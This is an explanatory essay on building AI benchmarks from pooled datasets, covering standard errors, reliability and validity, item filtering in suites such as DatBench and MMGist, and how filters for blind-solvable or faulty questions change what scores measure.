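# Building AI benchmarks from pooled datasets: item quality, item quantity and what the score measures

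## How a benchmark is built from existing datasets

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers that researchers use to compare models. Its builders can write the questions themselves, but they often take them from other sources. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.

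Merging several old datasets can easily produce more questions than anyone wants to run, so the builder then has to remove some. The ones to remove include questions with wrong answer keys, questions that can be answered without looking at the attached picture, and questions so easy or so garbled that every model gets the same score, which makes them useless for comparing models.

An *item* is one test question, including its input, such as a passage or an image, its reference answer and its scoring rule. The *pool* is all the candidate items from the source datasets, before any are removed. A filter divides the pool into a kept set and a removed set. The *suite* is the items that the builder finally keeps and scores, plus the rule that combines their results into one number or a few. To decide what to keep, builders often run a group of models, called the *panel*, on the pool and look at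 which items those models get right.

### Accuracy and its standard error

Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. A different draw of questions from the same source would have given a somewhat different share, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

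A single right-or-wrong result has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ of them divides that variance by $n$, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the units of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a fictional model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions. Its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%. Because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, deleting three quarters of the questions at random would only double it.

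Miller's formula treats the questions as independent random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Questions about the same passage are not independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when it accounted for this grouping. The same concern applies to any visual pool where many questions share a picture. Selecting items by a rule violates the assumption of random drawing more seriously, because the filtered suite is at best a random sample of the questions that would pass the filter.

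Benchmark builders therefore have to choose which population of questions the score should describe. NIST, the US standards agency, separated two quantities in its *New Report* of February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the selection of items is an added source of error. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboard readers presumably care about generalized accuracy, which describes a *target population* of questions beyond the ones on the test.

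### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, single out test-retest reliability, the extent to which measurements taken at different times agree when the thing being measured has not changed. For a benchmark, one can check whether scores agree when the same model answers again, or when new items are drawn from the same source. A standard error partly captures this, but few builders report one. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

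A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Even a perfectly repeatable score can be invalid. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Writers of such exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those problems could be very stable from run to run and still be a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers.

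*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, divides measurement errors into random and systematic ones. Adding items to a test averages out the random errors but leaves the systematic ones unchanged. Reliability and validity are not wholly separate, since Jacobs and Wallach point out that low reliability makes validity hard to assess.

Researchers can check validity by testing whether scores correlate more strongly between benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability than between benchmarks that claim to measure different ones. If a mathematics test predicts scores on history trivia as well as it predicts scores on another mathematics test, there is little evidence that it measures mathematics in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks, but one of its limitations is that the concepts they claim to measure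 are often underspecified. Pooled suites are more prone to this problem than most benchmarks because their builders combine several loosely defined concepts under one label.

### From choosing tasks to choosing items

Benchmark builders have pooled and pruned existing datasets for years, though at first they pruned whole tasks. GLUE, an early and influential suite, combined nine language-understanding tasks built on existing public datasets and reported a single overall score. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*. They put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and rejected those with restrictive licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They tested the remaining tasks on people and on a baseline built on BERT, a leading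 language model at the time, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. The final benchmark had eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE.

SuperGLUE mostly left the examples within each task unchanged. One exception was CommitmentBank, a set of short texts about what a speaker believes, where it kept only examples on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. Modern benchmarks filter items in a similar way, but the 2019 paper mentions this filter only as a detail in its description of the dataset.

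BIG-bench Hard relied even more on model results to select its tasks. Its parent, BIG-bench, was a community effort in which 450 authors contributed 204 tasks. Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the builders of BIG-bench Hard kept 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. They also required each task to have more than 100 examples and an answer format that a program could mark. They then drew up to 250 questions at random from each selected task, for a total of 6,511.

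This kept the benchmark difficult for a while. By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) noted in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the benchmark had disappeared from the latest model reports. They also found faults that selecting whole tasks was unlikely to catch. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever an item had three line commands, so a model could score without working out any geometry. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with new ones instead of pruning again, and made each new task harder until two reference models scored below 70%.

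Benchmark builders also began to select individual items instead of whole tasks. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) merged existing test sets into one growing pool from which a user draws a custom benchmark by query. A biochemist could type "antibodies" and get a ranking of models on the matching items. These queries select items by topic, but the same kind of pool also allows selection by quality.

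### DatBench

The fullest recent example of selection by quality is DatBench, a suite for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built it at the company DatologyAI and describe the process in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*. They gathered 33 datasets and sorted them into nine capabilities: charts, documents, text in natural scenes, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, grounding (locating the thing a phrase refers to), counting, diagrams and tables, and general questions. The pool held 471,120 items according to one of the paper's tables and 460,325 according to another. Their panel was 27 small models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

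They then took four steps, in this order:

1. They changed the answer format, away from plain multiple choice.
2. They dropped blind-solvable items, which panel models answer correctly without the image. (Asked the colour of a toilet it cannot see, a model guesses white.)
3. They dropped faulty items, whose reference answer is wrong, ambiguous or impossible to determine from the image. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the items that the whole panel had failed.
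4. From what remained they selected by discrimination, meaning that they preferred items on which success goes with a high overall score.

The first step keeps every item but changes what counts as a right answer. With four options, a model that guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time, and the options can give the answer away. Where they could, Joshi and colleagues deleted the options, had the model write its own answer, and used another language model to judge whether that answer matched the reference. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Some items make no sense without their options, such as a puzzle that asks which of several pictures comes next. One remedy is circular evaluation, which presents the item several times with the options rotated and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options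 and four rotations, a blind guesser's chance of credit drops from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

The project has two releases. DatBench-Full contains everything left after the first three steps. DatBench is the smaller set left after all four, with up to a fifth of each subset reserved for valid items that the entire panel fails. Joshi and colleagues recommend DatBench for repeated use during development and DatBench-Full for final reports. DatBench runs 13 times faster on average than the original datasets. The saving matters because models that reason at length before they answer take a long time to test. According to the paper, one pass through the original collection on an H100, a data-centre chip, took about 9 hours for Phi-3.5-vision and about 175 hours for the reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

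Joshi and colleagues argue that they can discard so much because the pool is far larger than the test needs, which lets them "prioritize rigorous data quality over raw quantity". They accept that strict filters will remove some valid hard items along with the bad ones, because plenty remain. They also want builders to treat evaluation as a data-curation problem, and they cite their company's earlier work on training data as a precedent. The company, DatologyAI, is in the data-curation business, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

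Discarding items adds little sampling error, at least for the pool as a whole. A model with 65.5% accuracy on 470,000 independent items has a standard error of 0.07 points, and randomly removing half of the items would raise it to 0.10. But the items are very unevenly spread across datasets. Two datasets, VQA-v2 (everyday photographs) and OCR-VQA (book covers), together supply about two thirds of the pool, while LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, has 448 items. In spatial reasoning, the quality filters left so few items that the models' scores on DatBench and DatBench-Full match to the decimal, presumably because the fourth step had nothing left to cut.

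The other difficulty is that filters do not delete items at random, however large the surplus. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the panel models, gets 80.4% on the original counting items, 76.5% on those in DatBench-Full and 92.4% on those in DatBench. Only the choice of items differs between these scores. Some of the difference may come from removing errors, and some from a change in what the score measures.

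## When fewer, better items give a better comparison

Filtering can raise or lower every score without making a test better at telling two models apart. *Resolution* measures that ability by dividing the difference between two models' scores by the standard error of that difference. A 2-point lead with a standard error of 1 point has a resolution of 2, roughly the level at which researchers conventionally stop attributing a lead to chance.

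The mildest kind of bad item favours neither model and only adds noise, like a garbled question that models answer more or less at random. Suppose a test has $G$ good items, on which one model beats the other by $d$ on average, and $B$ of these bad items, on which neither has an advantage. Over the whole test the expected difference shrinks to $dG/(G+B)$. If every item adds the same amount of random variation, with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the difference is $s/\sqrt{G+B}$. Dividing one by the other gives

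$$\text{resolution} = \frac{d}{s}\cdot\frac{G}{\sqrt{G+B}}$$

A perfect filter would remove all the bad items and none of the good ones, leaving a resolution of $(d/s)\sqrt{G}$. If $b$ is the share of bad items in the pool, the perfect filter therefore multiplies resolution by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-b}}$$

Removing bad items improves resolution only modestly unless they make up a large share of the pool. If 5% of the items are bad, removing them all raises resolution by 2.6%. If 40% are bad, the increase is 29%, the same gain as enlarging the unfiltered test from 1,000 items to 1,667 of the same mixed quality. For perfect filtering to double the resolution, three quarters of the pool would have to be bad.

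### Filters that make mistakes

Real filters miss some bad items and drop some good ones. The example in the table is a filter that catches 80% of the bad items and drops 20% of the good ones, run on 1,000 items. The table gives squared resolution without the constant $d/s$, which is $G^2/(G+B)$. This is the number of flawless items that would give the same resolution.

| Share of bad items | Before filtering | After this filter | After a perfect filter |
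|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 902 (950 good, 50 bad) | 750 (760 good, 10 bad) | 950 |
| 40% | 360 (600 good, 400 bad) | 411 (480 good, 80 bad) | 600 |

The same filter does harm on the clean pool and helps on the dirty one. If a filter keeps a share $a$ of the good items and a share $c$ of the bad ones, a little algebra shows that it raises resolution only when

$$b > \frac{a(1-a)}{a-c}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, this filter breaks even when 27% of the items in the pool are bad. Wrong answer keys alone are usually much rarer than that. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found label errors in 3.3% of items on average across ten major benchmarks. At that rate, a filter that catches 80% of the errors improves the comparison only if it drops fewer than about 2.6% of the good items.

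Statistical screens for bad items are usually rated by the probability that a randomly chosen bad item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, as in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026). That probability does not depend on how common bad items are, but the benefit of deleting the suspicious items does. Deleting everything a highly rated screen flags can therefore make a benchmark with few bad items worse.

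Hardy and colleagues propose putting the worst items at the front of a human reviewer's queue rather than deleting them automatically. On the pool with 5% bad items, the filter above flags 40 bad items and 190 good ones. If a reviewer checks those 230 and restores the good ones, the pool keeps 950 good items and 10 bad. That is worth 940 flawless items, compared with 750 if all the flagged items are deleted.

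*MMGist* is a suite that Yuan and colleagues cut from 18 vision-language benchmarks, reducing 23,250 items to 7,262. Late in the process, simple rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 remaining items as possibly faulty. Five models reviewed the flagged items, and human experts checked those the models judged faulty, confirming 1,569. If the experts' verdicts are right and the faulty items are pure noise, the 8,831 items would have compared models about as well as 5,972 flawless ones. Deleting every flagged item would have left only 3,354 items, while deleting just the confirmed faults left 7,262.

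The formula also assumes that the good items a filter drops are typical, but they may be the best on the test. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *RankJudge*, a benchmark for models that act as judges, in which each model has to find a planted flaw in one of two conversations. They labelled 120 of their 703 usable pairs by hand and found that the ambiguous and mislabelled ones were mostly among the hardest pairs, which are also the most informative for separating strong judges. In the example with 40% bad items, the filter gives no gain if the good items it wrongly drops show a difference about a quarter larger than average.

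Tang and colleagues cut the hardest 5% of pairs anyway, but putting them back barely changed the ranking of the 21 judges. The rank correlation between the new and published rankings was at least 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and the top ten judges kept their places. So the cut did little harm, but it doesn't seem to have improved the ranking much either.

### When the bad items favour one model

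Bad items often favour one model over another. A question that models can answer without its picture favours the model with the stronger language component. Questions written by a model can favour that model. In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had generated the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

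Suppose that model A leads its rival by 2 points on the good items and trails by 5 points on the bad ones. With 40% bad items, the expected difference over the pool is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$$

Model A is better on the questions that matter, but it scores 0.8 points behind on the pool. Adding more items of the same kind would only make this wrong difference more precise. *Bias* here means the part of the error in a score difference that does not shrink as items are added, and in this pool it is 2.8 points.

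Now run the same imperfect filter. Out of 1,000 items, 480 good and 80 bad ones survive, and the expected difference becomes

$$\frac{480 \times 2 - 80 \times 5}{560} = +1.0$$

A is ahead again, though by half of its true lead. The standard error is larger with fewer items. For two models near 50% accuracy, tested on independent samples of $n$ items each, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, which is 3.0 points with 560 items and 0.3 points with 56,000.

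| Items scored | Expected lead of A | Standard error | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, unfiltered | −0.8 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 560, filtered | +1.0 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 100,000, unfiltered | −0.8 | 0.22 | 0.02% |
| 56,000, filtered | +1.0 | 0.30 | 99.96% |

With the small pool, neither version of the test can show which model is better. With the large pool, the unfiltered test will almost certainly rank the worse model higher, while the filtered test will almost certainly rank the two correctly. The main argument for discarding items from a large pool is that a builder with items to spare can accept more sampling error in exchange for less bias.

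The pool size at which filtering improves the comparison depends on the share of bad items. Filtering helps when it lowers the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. With 40% bad items, this happens above about 570 items. With 5% bad items, filtering reduces the bias only from 0.35 points to 0.09, so the pool needs about 13,000 items before filtering helps. Above that size, the filter that lost resolution on the clean pool is still the right choice if the bad items favour one side.

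All this assumes that the filter drops good items without regard to which model does well on them. If A instead leads by 10 points on the 120 good items the filter wrongly drops, its lead on the remaining good items is zero. The filtered test then puts A 0.7 points behind, nearly the same result as before filtering. A larger pool doesn't fix this, because the filter makes the same mistake at every size.

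Filtering items cannot remove biases that come from outside them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. A single judge may prefer some systems' answers for reasons unrelated to quality, and adding more questions does not average out that error. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single judge therefore cannot exceed 0.600 on MT-Bench, 0.706 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.792 on Arena-Hard, three benchmarks of chat assistants, however many items they contain. On three of the four item sets studied, two judges with 30 items were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of items. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match them.

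DatBench uses a single judge model, Qwen3-30B, to mark the free-form answers, and ten of the 27 panel models are also Qwen models. Any bias towards those models may be negligible, because matching an answer to a reference is much less subjective than rating a chat reply. But if the judge does favour them, none of the filters removes that bias.

### What pairing and clustering change

The calculations so far assume that the two models' results are independent. Usually both models answer the same items, so their results can be *paired* item by item. Each item then contributes a variance close to the share of items that exactly one model gets right. Two unrelated models at 50% accuracy differ in this way on half of the items, which gives the standard error of 3.0 points for 560 items. If two models differ on only 20% of the items, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

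*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to get the same questions right, so a paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can. The paper separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the prediction noise, so a builder who halves the test and uses the saved computing time for repeated answers recovers only part of the lost precision.

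Pairing does not reduce bias, and because it shrinks the standard error, a wrong result can reach statistical significance with fewer items.

When two models are compared on the same items, an item that both get right adds nothing to the difference between them or to its variance. Suppose that models A and B disagree on 200 items of a 1,000-item test, and that A is right on 110 of those and B on 90. A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Deleting 500 items that both models answer correctly raises the lead to 4 points and the standard error to 2.8. Both have doubled, so the comparison is no more precise. Deleting such items does save money, which may be reason enough to do it.

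A wider spread of scores is poor evidence of a better test. Yuan and colleagues report that filtering improved discrimination between models by 78%, measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. Part of that gain comes from a 20.3% fall in the mean. The standard deviation grew by only about a fifth to two fifths, depending on whether that fall is relative or in percentage points. Keeping 31% of the items also raises the standard error by about 79% if each item is as noisy as before. By this rough estimate, the filtered suite separates models less sharply than the full pool did. Removing bias may still justify the cuts, since models could often answer 9,465 of the deleted items without the picture.

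The same reasoning applies to DatBench's filter for faulty items, which checked only items that every panel model had failed. Such an item adds no difference or variance among the panel models, so within a single dataset, removing it raises every model's accuracy by the same factor and doesn't change the order or the resolution. Removing it starts to matter when testing a stronger model that would have answered correctly but been marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

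Clustering affects the cost of deletion, because each extra question about the same picture adds less information than a question about a new one. With $m$ questions per picture and a correlation $\rho$ between results on the same picture, $n$ items carry as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 pictures with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 items are worth 182 independent ones. If a filter removes half of the questions about every picture, the remaining 500 are worth 167, so half the test has gone at almost no cost. But if it removes 50 whole pictures, the remaining 500 are worth only 91. Faults that belong to the question are therefore cheaper to delete than faults that belong to the picture, such as low resolution.

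### An experiment with fewer subtasks

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a smaller test can compare models better. The team works at the Allen Institute for AI, where researchers try out training data on small models before training a large one. These trials are useful only if the data that works best for the small models also works best for the large one.

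They define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest score difference between any two models of similar training cost, divided by the mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}$$

*Noise* is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. It is calculated by scoring the last several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals, and dividing the standard deviation of their scores by the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. It resembles resolution, but the noise comes from the training run rather than the draw of questions, so adding questions won't necessarily average it out.

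To test the ratio, they used models trained on 25 different collections of text, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of collections that the small models ranked in the same order as the large models did. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

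Heineman and colleagues then tried to improve the benchmarks by dropping parts of them. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is the average over 57 subtasks such as law or chemistry. The researchers ranked the subtasks by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. With only the top 16 subtasks, the ratio was higher than with all 57, and decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The researchers did the same with about 33,000 questions they had generated with AutoBencher, which uses a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Decision accuracy there was 5 points higher with six subtasks than with the full set.

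These gains are small. Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs, so 2.6 points is about eight pairs and 5 points is 15. The pairs aren't independent, because each collection appears in 24 of them, so a change in one collection's rank could account for much of the improvement on MMLU.

Heineman and colleagues also used the same 1-billion-parameter models to choose the subtasks and to evaluate that choice. They calculated each subtask's ratio from these models' scores, then tested how well the small models' results predicted the 1-billion-parameter models' ranking. A subset on which the larger models are well spread out, with steady scores, will tend to give a ranking that is easy to predict. A direct test would be to choose the subtasks on, say, 15 of the collections and measure decision accuracy on the other ten, but they report no such test.

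Their second experiment comes closest to an outside check. It used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model that had no part in the selection. Dropping the noisy subtasks of MMLU cut the prediction error by 32%, which is encouraging, though the result comes from one large model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) tests how much estimates for individual items depend on which models are included. Using the results of 122 models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it recalculates each item's difficulty and discrimination, leaving out one developer's models at a time. The estimates stayed fairly stable. This makes it more plausible that items chosen using some models would suit others, but the paper did not select a subset and test it on new models.

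A low signal-to-noise ratio is weak evidence that an MMLU subtask contains many faulty questions. Heineman and colleagues looked at the 20 subtasks in which an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of questions. Ten of them were also among the 20 subtasks with the lowest ratio. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from MMLU's 57 subtasks would share seven on average, and would share ten or more about 7.5% of the time.

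The results on test size are more convincing. In random samples from several benchmarks, the measures improved as the sample grew to about 1,000 questions, then levelled off for some benchmarks. A sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, had less noise than the full AutoBencher set. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions also gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long.

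Heineman and colleagues also got such gains without deleting questions, by replacing right-or-wrong marks with a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. This raised decision accuracy from 89% to 92% on MMLU and from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems that small models almost always fail. For small models whose probabilities are available, a builder would do well to try this scoring before discarding questions.

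### Surplus is local

Accepting more sampling error to reduce bias requires a surplus of items for each ability the suite reports. DatBench's pool has a surplus for only some abilities. According to *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 214,354 of the pool's 460,325 items come from VQA-v2 and 100,424 from OCR-VQA, but neither dataset helps a builder who has too few questions about spatial reasoning.

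The table shows what the filters removed from four of the nine capabilities. The last column gives the smallest number of items that could remain, which is the number left if no item failed both filters.

| Capability | Items at the start | Removed as blind-solvable | Removed as faulty | Left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 220,413 | 158,841 | 2,112 | 59,460 |
| Counting | 39,080 | 16,263 | 491 | 22,326 |
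| Mathematics and logic | 12,368 | 5,908 | 725 | 5,735 |
| Spatial reasoning | 8,462 | 1,606 | 3,560 | 3,296 |

The general questions category lost nearly three quarters of its items and still has plenty. If two new models near 50% accuracy were scored on independent samples as large as the remaining set, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.3 points. For spatial reasoning, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so a real difference of 1 point would usually go undetected.

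The shortage would also explain why the spatial scores are the same in both releases. Joshi and colleagues compare DatBench with random subsets of 5,000 items, and if 5,000 was also the target for each capability, spatial reasoning may have had fewer than that before selection began. Their filter counts don't support their claim that the two releases are also similar in size for counting, since at least 22,000 counting items remained after filtering. The counting scores also differ widely between the releases.

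The smallest part of the pool, the spatial items, also had the highest share of faulty items. The judge removed 42% of them, mostly because the pictures were too coarse to show the answer, but less than 1% of the general items. Other pools are likely to show the same pattern, because easy photographs with simple questions are easy to collect in bulk, while hard scenes need careful annotation and tend to come in small sets.

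*MMGist* is just as uneven on a smaller scale. Yuan and colleagues kept 31% of items on average, but they kept 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, and 15.7% of those from MMMU, a collection of university-level exam questions.

A builder who is short of items for one capability can sometimes repair flawed ones instead of deleting them, for example by correcting a wrong answer key. Repair does not work for a street scene in which the sign is four pixels high, so the builder has to collect new pictures.

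## Removing questions that can be answered without the input

A vision-language model can answer some picture questions without the picture, because it includes a language model with a good deal of general knowledge. It then gets the same credit as a model that used the picture. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* describes three kinds of these questions. Some need only general knowledge. For example, one AI2D question is about the number of stages in a mosquito's development, which is four whatever the diagram shows. Others contain the whole problem in their wording. In a question from MathVision, a set of competition problems, Mary writes the numbers from 1 to 30, and the model must count how often she writes the digit 2. The text is enough to work out the answer, 13. In the third kind, the correct answer is the typical one, so a model can guess it, such as white for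 the color of a toilet.

The mosquito and digit questions can be answered without their pictures. Nobody can know the colour of a particular toilet without looking at it, so a model that answers "white" without the picture has only made a guess that is likely to be right. A filter that counts correct blind answers treats all three questions the same way.

### The filter in DatBench

Joshi and colleagues asked all 27 panel models every question without the image. They counted how many models still answered each question correctly and dropped the question if the count passed a threshold. They chose the threshold for each dataset after looking at how its counts were distributed.

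For most open questions the threshold is 1, because a model has almost no chance of guessing the exact answer. The threshold is higher where a lucky guess is more likely. For questions with four options it is 6, which is a quarter of 27, rounded down. For the two counting datasets it is 4 and 6, because small numbers are common answers.

| Capability | Threshold, by dataset | Removed as blind-solvable |
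|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1 or 6 | 72% |
| Charts | 1 | 48% |
| Mathematics and logic | 1 or 6 | 48% |
| Text in natural scenes | 1 or 5 | 43% |
| Counting | 4 or 6 | 42% |
| Documents | 1 | 40% |
| Grounding | 1 | 28% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1 or 8 | 19% |
| Diagrams and tables | 1 or 5 | 16% |

The filter removed 254,146 of 471,120 items, or 54%. General questions account for 62% of the removed items. The filter removed 38% of the items outside that category.

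The figure for charts and the paper's appendix, which describes ChartQA and its variants as having "near-zero blind solvability", can both be true. If each of the 27 models correctly answered an independent random 2.4% of the chart questions without the image, 48% of the questions would have at least one correct blind answer. Filtering with a panel of this size can therefore remove about half of a dataset even when each model can answer very few of the questions blind.

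### How many sound items go by luck

Call an item sound if a model without the image can only guess at it. If each model guesses correctly with probability $g$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 27 does so is

$$1-(1-g)^{27}$$

Joshi and colleagues use the same formula to argue against multiple choice, but they don't apply it to their own filter. They also describe the filter's threshold inconsistently. In the main text, they discard an item "solved by even a single model", but in a figure caption and the appendix, the number of correct models must exceed the threshold, so a threshold of 1 requires two correct models. The table shows how many sound items the filter would remove under each reading.

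| Chance of a correct guess | Removed if one model is enough | Removed if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 5% | 75% | 39% |
| 10% | 94% | 77% |
| 50% (yes or no) | practically all | practically all |

A guessing rate of 5% is plausible for open questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked six open models the original questions for 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Some of the correct answers without the image must come from knowledge rather than luck, but on this evidence a guessing rate of a few percent is ordinary.

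The last row of the table matters for VQA-v2, the largest dataset in the pool, because VQA-v2 contains yes/no questions and has a threshold of 1. Under independent guessing, essentially none of those questions would remain, no matter how much they depended on the picture.

The filter works better on multiple-choice items, but still badly. With four options, an average of 6.75 models would guess correctly, which is close to the threshold of 6. The filter would remove 53% of sound items if more than 6 models have to be correct, and 70% if 6 is enough.

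Models' guesses are not independent, because models learn from similar text and tend to guess the same answers. If all 27 models always gave the same blind answer, the filter would remove only 5% of the sound open questions in the example, 25% of the four-option ones and half of the yes/no ones.

The blind filter removed far fewer spatial items from MME-RealWorld, a set of high-resolution scenes and tables, than the calculation predicts. Joshi and colleagues kept the set as multiple choice but list a threshold of 1, so independent guessing would have removed nearly all of it. MME-RealWorld supplies 7,698 of the 8,462 spatial items, but the filter removed only 1,606 spatial items in total, so it removed at most 21% of the MME-RealWorld items in that category. The models may have declined to answer without an image or settled on the same option, or the filter that was run may differ from the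 one in the table. The percentages above are therefore best read as what the rule permits, since nobody has measured how many sound items it removed from this pool.

A higher threshold would keep more sound items with little loss in detection. If items were removed only when more than 10 of the 27 blind answers were correct, chance alone would remove about 5% of sound four-option items instead of 53%. The filter would still remove an item 96% of the time if nine models could answer it without the input and the other 18 guessed.

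Two benchmarks from 2024 set the threshold for removal differently. MMStar excluded questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and people then chose the final set. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the exam collection MMMU, began by dropping questions that at least three of four text-only models answered correctly, according to *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026). Four models guessing independently at random would meet that condition on about 5% of four-option questions. Requiring correct answers from a large majority of a small panel therefore removes far fewer sound questions by chance than requiring only one or two from a large panel.

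### Changing the format and keeping the item

Guessing is easy when a question lists answer options, so a builder can also remove the options. DatBench's builders started by doing this, which cut average accuracy on AI2D from 77.56% to 40.53%.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of that drop. If models either know the answer or pick one of four options at random, an accuracy of 77.6% means that they know the answer to about 70% of the questions. Guessing then accounts for 7.5 of the 37 points. The rest has several possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Options let a model recognise an answer that it could not have produced, or eliminate the wrong ones. Removing the options can also make a question vague, and the judge model may reject a correct answer because it is worded differently.

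Joshi and colleagues say the two formats agree more closely for strong models than for weak ones. But the model with the best multiple-choice score also lost nearly 35 points, close to the average loss, so the formats agree only slightly more for strong models, if at all.

Converting multiple-choice items to open questions helps filtering mainly by making lucky guesses less likely. MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, has a threshold of 6 for its multiple-choice items and 1 for those converted to open questions. Conversion doesn't stop a model from using what it already knows, though. For example, a model that knows the life cycle of the mosquito can still write "4" without the input.

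Some multiple-choice questions don't work as open-ended ones. A question that begins "Which of the following" needs the list that follows. In MMBench and MME-RealWorld, the options often indicate what kind of answer is expected. Some MME-RealWorld questions ask for the number of objects in a very crowded scene, where an exact count is hardly possible. With options, these questions test whether the model can distinguish tens from hundreds, which is reasonable, but requiring the exact number would make them faulty.

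For items that need their options, DatBench uses circular evaluation, where a model must answer correctly under every rotation of the options. The chance level of 1 in 256 applies only to a model that guesses afresh in each round. A model that always picks the first option gets no credit. However, circular evaluation still rewards guessing typical answers. A model that guesses "white" from the content will pick it in every position, and on a sound item that guess is right one time in four if the answers are evenly spread.

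It also gives a model credit for an item only if the model answers correctly in all four rounds. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each round would get credit for only about 66% of items. That may be a fair penalty for inconsistency, but it makes scores hard to compare with ordinary accuracy, and the evaluation takes four times as many runs.

Rotation would be more useful inside the blind filter. The threshold of 6 suggests that Joshi and colleagues scored the blind answers in the ordinary way. If they had required a correct blind answer under all four rotations, and the 27 models had guessed independently at random, at least one model would have passed on 10% of sound items and at least two on 0.5%.

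### Typical answers go and unusual ones stay

Better thresholds and rotation reduce the errors caused by lucky guesses. They don't help with the toilet question, because the models give the same answer to it, and that answer is usually true.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of toilets, 90 of them white, and each item asks what color the toilet is. Every blind model answers "white", so the filter removes the 90 white toilets and keeps the other ten. The removed and kept items have the same wording, and a person would have to look at the picture to answer any of them. They differ in the answer. The filter has therefore removed questions that need vision just as much as the kept ones but have an ordinary answer, so it would be wrong to describe the kept set as the questions that need vision.

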